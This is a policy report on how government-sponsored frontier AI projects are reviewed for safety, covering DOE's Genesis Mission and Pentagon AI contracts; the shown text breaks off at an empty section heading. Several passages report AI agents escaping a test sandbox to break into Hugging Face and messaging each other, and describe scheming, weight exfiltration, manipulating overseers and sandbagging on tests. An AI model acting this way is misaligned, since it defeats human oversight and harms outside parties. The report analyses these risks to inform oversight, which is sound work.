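# Safety review of government-sponsored frontier AI projects

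## What it means to review a government's own AI project

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. Private companies do most of that work. Governments fund some of it, buy its products and increasingly direct it, and some people want governments to build frontier models themselves. In a safety review of such a project, someone other than the people doing the work examines whether the project could cause serious harm and whether it should go ahead. The project's sponsor is the government body that funds, buys or directs it. If the sponsor reviews the project itself, or leaves the review to people who answer to the sponsor, the result is self-review.

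The state can, at least in principle, act as an outside check on a private developer. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examine the main European, Californian and New York rules for frontier developers and find many problems. The California and New York laws, for instance, require companies to summarise every quarter how they use their own models internally, but give the authorities no independent way to verify these summaries. The basic arrangement is still sound enough, because the public authority is separate from the company and loses nothing of its own by telling it to stop.

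That arrangement fails when the state is the sponsor. The officials who would have to halt the work now belong to the government that paid for it and wants the results. They need not be careless, since a government has obvious reasons to avoid a disaster in its own project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, sees one advantage in state control. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all cognitive work.) A single government project could set one list of danger signs that trigger a pause, with no rival company at home to undercut it. But she also thinks that when tests are inconclusive, a sponsor that fears a foreign adversary may accept some risk of catastrophe rather than fall behind, and that organisations tend to favour staff whose safety assessments are less conservative. The pressure to hurry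 is probably the stronger influence, because the government is likely to have started the project in order to reach AGI before a rival.

People have long disagreed about how separate reviewers should be from the people whose work they review. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, mainly about hazardous chemicals, which distinguished describing a risk as accurately as possible from deciding which risks are worth running. The Council wanted the two jobs kept distinct in principle but did not recommend separate staff, because people who work apart talk to each other less. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes of AGI justify a separate team anyway, with weekly meetings to make up for the distance. The Council's concern still applies, because outside reviewers find out less about a project, even though they are harder to pressure.

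### Three forms of sponsorship

Government sponsorship can mean work in government laboratories, contracts with private developers, or a centralised project. Whichever form it takes, a reviewer needs permission from whoever holds the model, the data and the test results.

In laboratory work, such as the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, the sponsor owns the site. A model that laboratory staff train there will usually be stored on government computers, along with its training data and test records, so a reviewer needs to approach only the sponsor. Review is more complicated if the laboratory runs a company's model on its own machines, because the company then holds some of the knowledge about the model.

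When a company builds a model and a government agency pays to use it, as in the Pentagon's contracts with AI developers, the company will usually keep the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of its own tests. The agency has the data it feeds into the model and knows how it uses the answers. A reviewer with full access to the company might therefore learn what the model can do but nothing about what the government does with it, while a reviewer inside the agency might have the opposite problem. The contract determines how much the company and the agency must show each other, but the reviewer is not a party to it.

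A centralised project is a single national effort to build frontier AI under direct government control. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a US government might set one up without nationalising any company, because the Defense Production Act allows the executive to compel firms to accept national defence contracts and to control the distribution of scarce materials. On her account, if the project took up the available computing power, nobody else could train a large model. Whether the Act could be used this way is contested. She also points out that the project might draft many or most of the AI companies' employees, which would leave fewer qualified outsiders to review it. The three forms can overlap, since a centralised project could itself be set up as a defence contract.

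### What a review examines, and when

One of the four main subjects of a frontier AI safety review is dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Hastings-Woodhouse complained in 2025 that many tests measured tasks that fell far short of a catastrophe, and she asked for harder ones that check whether a model could guide an amateur through the whole process of designing and using a bioweapon.

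Loss of control, by contrast, does not require any human to intend harm. A model might copy its own weights to outside computers, manipulate the people overseeing it, or speed up AI research until humans can no longer follow it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on how developers use their own systems, one of the two central threats is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend.

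Reviewers also look at the security of the weights. Government involvement has the most to offer here. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that companies may be unable to keep out a determined foreign state without government help.

The last subject is misuse by the operator. Kwon and Casper describe how developers often run internal versions of their models that comply with any request, because public models' refusals get in the way of research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists misuse by a laboratory's own insiders among the risks. In a government project the operator is the government, and self-review is weakest here because the reviewers would have to ask what their own superiors might do with the model.

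Testing is the obvious way to investigate all this, but some models can tell a test from real use and may deliberately underperform when tested. Many people therefore want developers to produce a safety case as well: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The idea comes from older dangerous industries. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of American reactor designers, who must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a frontier model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also objects that a safety case cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of, and may give a false sense of safety about the rare failures that matter most. Hastings-Woodhouse largely accepts this for systems far beyond today's, and concludes that a project which took the standard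 seriously would probably have to pause at some stage. Until the science improves, a review will rest heavily on the reviewers' judgement, so it matters who they are.

A review can take place before training, before the developer starts using the model internally, or before release. Hastings-Woodhouse would add checkpoints after the first and largest stage of training and each time before the model gains access to new systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case to a board, and work would continue only if a supermajority agreed. Between checkpoints, the team would report at regular intervals, whenever a listed capability appeared, and whenever the model's "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better methods) had grown by a set factor. In 2025, she found that this factor was two in OpenAI's safety framework, four in Anthropic's and six in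 Google DeepMind's.

An AI model can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that the company had not intended for the public. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know of the breach until a week after it happened.

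A project that never releases its model therefore still needs review. Withholding the model from criminals and reckless users removes a large part of the misuse problem, but it does not address loss of control or misuse by the operator, and a secret model is if anything a better target for theft. People are also less likely to notice trouble because, as Kwon and Casper stress, internal use does not produce the user complaints, research studies and press stories that a public model does.

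Much existing and proposed oversight is tied to a model's release. Kwon and Casper found that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2025, would be enforced only once a system left the company. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, sets up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. A government may never release a model it builds for intelligence work or weapons design, and without a release date, the access period would never start.

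### Six questions about the reviewer

To say that a project "has a review" settles very little. The cases in the rest of this report differ in law, in country and in the kind of work under review, but one can put the same six questions to each:

1. Who appoints the reviewers, and who can remove them? People who may lose their posts over an unwelcome finding have a reason not to reach it.
2. Who pays them? A sponsor that controls the budget can starve a review without ever overruling it.
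3. What may they see? Reviewers can only judge the models, records and staff they can get at.
4. Do they have the expertise? Without it they must take the developers' word for what a test result means.
5. Can they stop work? A sponsor can listen politely to an adviser and carry on.
6. Who learns their findings? If only the sponsor does, nobody else can tell whether it acted on them.

In April 2026, the US government hired a director for the Commerce Department's AI testing body and fired the director within days, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The body, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

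Reviewers usually get partial access. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and METR called this an excellent precedent. But Forlini reported that OpenAI, the company under investigation, asked them to look only at the events of July 7 to 13, even though its own timeline shows agents leaving messages for each other from May.

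Expertise is hard to define. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating a good publication record in machine learning as a qualification to assess catastrophic risk, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic AI safety concepts. Familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how respondents perceived the risk, so whoever chooses the experts also influences the review's conclusion.

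Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. It criticized a plan, then under discussion, for national security officials to review private models without necessarily being able to block them. The objection seems right when a reviewer's findings are secret, but it goes a little too far when they are public. An adviser can still embarrass a sponsor by publishing, so lacking the power to stop work matters less.

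### Classification

Secrecy affects nearly all of the six questions. Governments classify information whose disclosure they think would damage national security, and in the United States a person generally needs both a security clearance and a need-to-know to see it. A security clearance is the government's finding, normally after a background investigation, that it can trust someone with secrets up to a certain level. Need-to-know is a narrower decision that the person requires particular information for an official task, so even the highest clearance doesn't give someone access to all classified information.

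The executive branch ordinarily decides what information is classified and who is cleared to see it. If the sponsor controls the information, it has a say in who can review the project and what they see, even where the law gives someone else the power to appoint reviewers. Requiring clearances also shrinks the pool of reviewers, since many of the people who know most about AI risk work at universities and non-profit organisations and may not have one. A cleared reviewer who finds something alarming cannot simply tell the public.

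Executive Order 14409 gives an idea of how this works in practice, although it concerns private models. The order classifies the process for measuring the models' hacking abilities. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that the government doesn't have to publish the wider framework either. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, both sets the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it, and that nobody outside can catch a mistake.

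Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because a detailed record of how a model helped its testers plan an attack would also help an attacker. Liu accepts this and proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres work for the government under long-term agreements and already have secure facilities and technical staff. She argues that they would be independent because they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. This is a good argument for private models, but the same reasoning counts against the centres when the Pentagon sponsors the model, because the Pentagon also funds them.

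Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create the project's board by statute and give it the same access to data centres, information and personnel as the contractors working on site. Board members would then not have to persuade the sponsor that they needed to know the contents of each file.

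## The Genesis Mission at the US Department of Energy

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025. In the order, he compared the programme to the Manhattan Project and put the Department of Energy (DOE) in charge. DOE was a natural choice because it owns some of the fastest supercomputers in the world and 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from particle physics to nuclear weapons.

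Most of the White House's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) deals with a computing system called the American Science and Security Platform. The platform will combine supercomputers and secure cloud services with the government's scientific data. DOE and its partners will use the data to train foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) for particular fields of science. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, will explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate routine research. The order also covers laboratories and factories in which an AI system directs the equipment. Safety matters more in these settings because an agent connected to a robotic laboratory can make a substance as well as describe one.

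An executive order cannot create new funding or legal powers. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025), an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, points out that the order gave specific instructions only to DOE, and that cooperation between agencies was more of an aspiration. The order also left open who could use the platform. By July 2026, 20 other agencies had joined, including the Pentagon and NASA, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*.

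### Who is in charge

Contractors run most of the national laboratories on DOE's behalf. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, directs the mission and reports to Energy Secretary Chris Wright. The nuclear weapons laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a part of DOE whose administrator also reports to Wright. The order gives "general leadership" of the effort to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He coordinates the agencies and issues guidance. Wright and Kratsios both report to Trump.

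The White House office oversees the Genesis Mission as a manager oversees a department. *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (Nuclear News, 2025) described its role as oversight, but *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2026), published when Kratsios announced the federal commitments in July 2026, described the White House as leading the mission. Gil told FedScoop, in *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, that his role was "to be responsible and accountable for the success of the mission". A laboratory scientist who thought a model was too dangerous to use would therefore take the concern to people whose job is to make the programme succeed. The president, to whom they answer, has dismissed concerns about AI safety as a hoax, according to The Straits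 Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives*.

### Security duties and safety duties

The order is thorough about security, which protects the project from theft, spying and sabotage, as distinct from safety, which protects people from harm the project might cause. Section 3 requires DOE to run the platform in line with classification rules, federal cybersecurity standards and supply chain security requirements, and to plan cybersecurity measures for bringing in outside datasets. Section 5 encourages other agencies to take similar precautions. It also requires strict controls on outside partners' access to data, models and computers, compliance with export rules, and the "highest standards of vetting" for anyone who wants to use the platform.

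The order has no equivalent provisions for safety. The word "safety" does not appear in it, and "risk" appears only in the phrases "risk-based cybersecurity measures" and "risk-based security measures". Section 4 required DOE to choose at least 20 scientific challenges for AI to work on. It names biotechnology and nuclear energy among the priority fields but attaches no special conditions to dangerous work in them. Under section 7, which is standard legal text, existing law still applies and nobody can sue the government for failing to follow the order.

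The order names no outside safety reviewer. Section 3 directs DOE to survey its robotic laboratories and the "technical and operational standards" they need. Those standards could well cover safety, but DOE would be setting them for its own laboratories. Kratsios could require safety tests in his guidance, but he leads the mission. The director of the White House budget office sees the annual report, though that office mainly deals with money and management. The order also doesn't take existing powers away from anyone, such as DOE's inspector general, who audits and investigates the department.

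The security duties help with safety to some extent. Careful vetting would keep some people who want to make bioweapons off the platform, good cybersecurity protects the model weights, and limits on access would make it harder for a misbehaving agent to reach other systems. But no provision requires anyone to assess what a model can do before a laboratory connects it to equipment, and none deals with misuse by DOE itself. An order that sets up a research programme doesn't have to contain every rule the programme will follow, and DOE can still add a safety review.

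### The annual report

Under section 6, the Energy Secretary must send the president a report every year, through Kratsios and the budget director. It must cover:

- the platform's capabilities and whether it is working
- progress in connecting the laboratories and other research partners
- who is using the platform, including students, and any training they receive
- research results, such as publications and prototypes
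- partnerships with companies and what came of them
- any legal powers or help from other agencies that the mission needs

This list does not clearly cover accidents or alarming test results. The Secretary could mention one under the first item, but could also leave it out and still comply with the order. The order does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to Congress.

The first report was due by November 24, 2026. On that day DOE issued a public fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Gil's office also marked the anniversary with a progress report and an open letter to colleagues, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission*. These documents cover some of the same topics as the report to the president, such as projects and partners, but they are publicity for the mission. It is unclear whether Wright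 delivered the required report, and there does not seem to be a public copy.

### Money, projects and partners

Congress had set aside money for this kind of work before the order was issued. Section 50404 of the 2025 reconciliation act, a large tax and spending law, gave DOE $150 million through September 2026 for "transformational artificial intelligence models". Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the section directs DOE to partner with industry to prepare large scientific datasets and create "self-improving" AI models for uses such as chip design and new energy technologies. "Self-improving" could mean something fairly routine, such as a model that learns from each new batch of experimental results, or it could mean a model that helps design its own successor, which is one of the ways people might lose control of AI. A safety reviewer would want to know which kind of model each project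 involves.

In December 2025, DOE announced its first investments in the mission, worth over $320 million and drawn partly from that act (*Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). Both chambers of Congress have since rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion budget for DOE's AI and quantum office, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate committee's draft for the 2027 budget year recommends a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. In late November 2026, DOE was still running on temporary funding that was due to expire on December 11. Gil said that a lack of money was limiting the mission. He also disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

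The other agencies fund the mission from their own budgets. A senior Pentagon official said in July that his department was on track to commit more than $1.3 billion in the 2027 budget year, FedScoop reported. If that figure and the Senate's both hold, the Pentagon will contribute nearly three times as much as DOE's three offices, and DOE will lead the mission without being its largest sponsor.

DOE had selected 297 projects at 369 institutions by October 2026. Of the first 278, universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest of these, Prometheus, will receive $60 million over three years to apply AI to designing, licensing, building and running nuclear reactors. The Idaho National Laboratory promises in *Genesis Mission funds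 AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) that people will stay involved in the AI's work.

Many of the other projects look harmless, such as faster simulations of the electric grid or better control of particle accelerators, but a few are in more sensitive areas. The awards DOE announced in October, in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), include one to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, so that models trained on it can help engineer crops and microbes, and another to build AI tools for designing enzymes. A tool that helps people design useful biological molecules might also help them design harmful ones.

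DOE's company partners include most of the leading AI developers. The first 24 organizations to sign agreements, listed in *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. On October 8, 2026, eleven companies pledged a total of $2.4 billion at a White House event. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, and smaller sums from six others. The figure seems sound, since a DOE fact sheet from late November put the total from partners at $2.5 billion.

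The companies are offering AI tools and computing credits, not cash, and The Straits Times noted that it was unclear how they would set the computing capacity aside for scientists. The pledges are still several times larger than the Senate committee's figure for DOE, so the mission depends heavily on some of the companies whose models a safety reviewer would have to examine.

### How much of this is frontier AI?

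In recent announcements, DOE calls almost everything in the mission "Super Intelligence". This is branding, because Trump has tried to rename AI "super intelligence" and DOE now uses the term for grid simulations and chip design. The term doesn't mean that the department has built a system that surpasses people.

The Genesis Mission mostly uses frontier models that companies built. When DOE demonstrated the platform in July 2026, one of the main features was a Model Access Gateway, which gives scientists access to commercial frontier models. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* quotes the demonstration video: "Pick your model, generate a key and you are working." Gil, who sees AI as a new instrument for doing science, has complained that discussion of the mission is "overly centric on the AI".

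DOE is also helping to develop some models. The clearest public example is Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model, which anyone will be able to download and run. Arcee AI (2026), the company leading development, says it will find the computing power, train the model and release it, while scientists at the national laboratories will supply material, help design the tests and judge the results. The model's first uses will include modernising old scientific code and managing long simulations. These are specialised tasks, and nothing in the plan suggests that the model will rival the leading general-purpose models.

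Genesis-Science-1 would still deserve careful review before its release, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copies. DOE wants more models like it. Bennet (2026), in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that the department hoped to support fields including biology and called "responsible AI development" a principle.

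The public knows much less about the secret part of the mission. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reports that NNSA will work on classified AI development and advanced model capabilities. One of the challenges added in July is to use AI agents to speed up the design of weapons components. The public cannot tell whether these agents will run on adapted commercial models or on models NNSA trains itself.

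On the public evidence, DOE is mainly a customer for frontier AI. Its use of AI still needs a safety review, because a laboratory that gives a commercial model restricted data, specialist software and control of its instruments has created a system that the model's developer may never have tested. DOE could become a frontier developer later. The order provides for computers that can support large-scale model training, so Wright could expand that work without a new order if he had the money.

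### The checks DOE describes

Gil told FedScoop that "from day one" everything in the mission had a "red-team, blue-team element". He was describing a cybersecurity exercise, in which teams simulate AI attacks on the platform, test its defences and improve them. In AI safety, red-teaming often means trying to get a model to do something dangerous. The cybersecurity exercise is worth doing, but it would not show whether a biology model could help someone make a pathogen.

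Another check comes from the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which DOE works with its partners. FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils Genesis Mission Consortium to spur partnerships* reported that some of its working groups would focus on model validation and reliability. Validation usually means checking that a model's predictions match reality. A model that predicted very accurately which molecules are poisonous would do well on such a test, but that accuracy would also make it more dangerous. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Consortium*, the consortium's members run the working groups, so the companies that supply the models could help validate them.

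The plans for Genesis-Science-1 go further. Arcee AI says that the model's tools will run in isolated environments, that it will not have blanket access to DOE's systems, and that people will approve decisions involving safety, security, publication and the use of resources. The system will also record the model's prompts, actions and conclusions, which would be very useful to a later investigator. But the company made these promises in a press release before the system existed, and it did not say that anyone outside the project would approve these decisions.

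DOE also put funding applications through a merit review, in which experts normally judge a proposal's scientific quality. So far the department has described only self-review, and little of it concerns dangers from the models. The department may do more than it has described, especially in its classified work.

### An AI agent in a biology laboratory

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the 17 labs, is developing AI for autonomous discovery in biology, as Jamison reported. Suppose a scientist there wants an enzyme that breaks down plastic at high temperatures. She sets up an agent, based on a commercial model, to design variants of a known enzyme, have robots make and test them, and use the results to design the next batch.

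Before she starts, DOE will have vetted her as a user. The company that built the model will probably have tested it for dangerous biological knowledge and trained it to refuse some requests. The laboratory might ask for a version with fewer refusals, like those developers use internally. The order doesn't assign any office to test that version.

The experiment itself may need approval. DOE's worker safety regulation requires its laboratories to have biosafety committees, which review work with disease-causing agents and check that the containment is good enough. If the experiment involved certain especially dangerous pathogens or toxins, the laboratory would also have to register with the Federal Select Agent Program. The health and agriculture departments run that program, and its inspectors do not answer to DOE. But both systems depend on what the scientist says she plans to do, and a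 plan to improve a harmless enzyme would probably pass easily.

The agent then designs several hundred variants overnight. One of them might resemble a toxin, by accident or because somebody has tampered with the agent. The biosafety committee won't see that variant, because it reviewed the project weeks ago. The company's automatic filters might catch it, or the scientist might if she reads the list. When the agent orders the DNA, the supplier may screen the order for known dangerous sequences, although Sokhansanj and Arnold noted in December 2025 that the White House had not finished several updates to the rules on dangerous biological research. If the laboratory makes its own DNA, no supplier screens it.

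Once the robots start work, the laboratory's ordinary precautions apply. The laboratory has containment equipment and trained safety staff, and workers can stop a job that puts them in immediate danger. DOE probably handles safety best at this stage, though a robotic laboratory running overnight may have nobody in it to notice a problem.

Finally, the agent reads the results and decides what to try next. If it tried to break into another computer system, the laboratory's cybersecurity staff would hopefully notice, and sooner than OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face. If it stayed within its permissions but gradually moved towards more hazardous experiments, there would be no break-in to detect. The scientist would have to spot the change herself, though she is using an agent partly so that she doesn't have to watch every step.

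### DOE's case for managing its own risks

DOE can reasonably argue that it is able to handle all this. Its laboratories have worked with plutonium, pathogens and state secrets for decades. They have secure computers, staff with clearances, containment facilities and emergency plans, and few universities or AI companies have all of these. Sokhansanj and Arnold think that the mission suits DOE's strengths and gives the government a chance to learn how to govern AI-driven science. Some in Congress also seem to trust the department, since the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make it an evaluator of private companies' models.

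A critic might accept that DOE has experience but reply that most of it is with hazards people understand. A laboratory knows how much plutonium it can safely keep in one place, but it has no such figure for an AI agent. Congress did not always consider DOE's experience sufficient even for nuclear work, and it eventually gave the department's weapons sites an outside safety board.

The argument also concerns only DOE's own laboratories, but universities lead most of the mission's projects. A university team has access to the platform's models and agents but may not have a weapons laboratory's habits or guards. Sokhansanj and Arnold raise a related problem with companies, which might combine federal models or data with privately funded experiments. Federal rules clearly cover government-funded research, but it is much less clear that they would cover this combined work.

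### The six questions

1. **Who appoints the reviewers, and who can remove them?** The order creates no safety reviewers. If Wright or Gil appointed some, they could presumably remove them too, and Trump can dismiss both men.
2. **Who pays them?** DOE would, from a budget that it has to win by showing Congress results. Members of the consortium's working groups may instead draw their salaries from the companies that supply the models.
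3. **What may they see?** DOE's own staff could see the laboratories' data and the records of what an agent did. What they could learn about a commercial model would depend on the company, and only people with clearances and a need-to-know could examine NNSA's classified work.
4. **Do they have the expertise?** In nuclear science, biology and computing, DOE has few equals. Jamison puts the number of specialists the mission can draw on at about 40,000. It is unclear how many of them know how to tell whether an AI agent is hiding something from its testers.
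5. **Can they stop work?** Wright and Gil can stop a project, and a biosafety committee can hold up an experiment. The order gives nobody outside the mission the power to stop a laboratory from using a model because the model itself is dangerous.
6. **Who learns their findings?** The annual report goes to Kratsios, the budget director and the president, and it need not mention safety. Under the order, Congress and the public are entitled to nothing.

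## The Pentagon's contracts with AI developers

The Pentagon, which may soon contribute more to the Genesis Mission than DOE does, also buys frontier AI for its own use. (Its legal name is the Department of Defense, though the Trump administration calls it the Department of War.) On July 14, 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. CDAO (2025) said the contracts were meant to speed up the military's adoption of advanced AI and apply it to national security problems.

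More details came out in September 2026, after a news site sued for the contract documents under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. The Pentagon could brief them on its missions and give them data for testing their models on military tasks.

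The contracts called for the companies to hold "risk forecasting" exercises, in which they would warn the Pentagon about dangers their next models might pose. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that the companies' forecasts so far had included little evidence. She is right about the conflict. The developers' warnings are still useful, because nobody else may know what their next models can do, but such warnings can't replace a review. It is unclear what review the Pentagon did before it signed. CDAO did not fully answer when DefenseScoop asked whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models.

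### Onto the classified networks

In 2026, the Pentagon began to extend these deals to its classified networks. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". xAI reached a deal in February and OpenAI amended its contract on February 27, but Anthropic refused the new terms.

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the startup Reflection. Noury (2026) reported in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* that the companies would deploy their systems for "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Financial Express reported in *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* that these networks carry some of the military's most sensitive information and that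 Oracle had also joined.

The Pentagon did not publish the contracts. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) cited an anonymous source who said that one company's agreement called for human oversight of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked for the full text of all eight agreements and an account of how the Pentagon tests models from different providers. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. Independent researchers therefore could not try Reflection's models as they can ChatGPT.

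Ordinary staff use AI through an official platform called GenAI.mil. Warren complained that the Pentagon's only evidence of success was usage figures, which showed that more than 1.3 million employees had written tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the platform at the end of August.

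### The Pentagon's own reviewers

CDAO buys AI for the whole department and also tests it. Since August 2025, it has answered to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whose job includes getting the military to adopt AI quickly. Hegseth's January strategy set a target of putting new models into use within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time for testing, and an official who recommends a delay will disappoint superiors who want fast adoption.

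The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is more independent of the officials who buy weapons. Congress created the post in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent. For a major weapons programme, the director must approve the plan for operational tests, in which troops use the system under realistic conditions. Before the Pentagon moves to full production, the director reports to both the Secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the system works. The Secretary can go ahead despite a bad report.

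That would be a useful model for AI, but the law mostly concerns major acquisition programmes, and a $200 million prototype contract falls below the usual spending threshold. The director can still designate a smaller programme for oversight. Operational tests are also narrower than a safety review. They could show that a model misidentifies vehicles in bad weather, but they were not designed to find out whether it hides its abilities from testers.

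In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size, arguing that much of its work was redundant. Its legal duties did not shrink in proportion. The remaining 46 people must cover ships, aircraft and missiles, and would struggle to examine a stream of new AI models too.

A separate review exists for autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once somebody has activated it. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military fields it:

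- Before development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
- Before fielding: the same panel, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering.

The exceptions include some human-supervised defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

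The reviewers can stop a weapon at two points, but they are all Pentagon leaders. One of those who must approve development, Michael, also oversees the office that buys the AI. The directive does not require a human to approve each shot. Warren asked Hegseth how the Pentagon decides what level of human judgment is "appropriate", and whether it plans to modify the directive. The Pentagon could modify it without a vote in Congress, since no US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons.

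Most military AI never reaches this panel. If a chatbot sifts intelligence and suggests a target, and an officer then orders a strike, the weapon is not autonomous under the directive, so the senior officials do not have to approve it. This is true even if the officer is tired and accepts every suggestion, and so may add very little judgement.

### Exemptions and new laws

Civilian agencies have stricter rules, at least on paper. A memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21 of April 2025, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and keep a human in charge of it. The memorandum and its companion on buying AI, M-25-22, both exempt national security systems. Executive Order 13960 of 2020, on trustworthy AI, also excludes AI used for defence or national security.

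In US law, a national security system is broadly one that handles classified information or supports intelligence work, weapons or the command of troops. Routine administrative systems, such as payroll, generally don't count. The Pentagon might therefore have to follow the budget office's rules when it uses a model to help decide who gets a benefit, but those rules wouldn't apply if it used the same model on a classified network to help plan an attack. The Biden administration tried to fill this gap in October 2024 with a separate framework for national security systems, which banned some uses and required risk assessments for others. Agencies were responsible for their own compliance, and a president can withdraw such a framework without asking Congress.

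Congress has started to write its own rules through the annual defence authorisation acts. Under section 1533 of the act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, the Pentagon had until June 2026 to set up a team, led by the head of CDAO, to oversee the assessment of AI models. The team must produce a common framework by June 2027, with standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use, and the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems against that framework by January 2028. Section 1535 creates a steering committee to study more advanced AI, including AGI, and report to Congress in early 2027. The act also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09.

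These requirements are sensible, but the Pentagon signed the classified-network agreements about a year before the framework is due. The people who will write and apply the framework also work for the Pentagon, so the Pentagon will still be reviewing itself, though in a more orderly way.

The authorisation act for fiscal 2027 is an opportunity to go further. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. It is unclear whether the bill will become part of the act. Reporting would help with accidents that suppliers can see, but they often can't see what happens on a classified network.

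### The dispute with Anthropic

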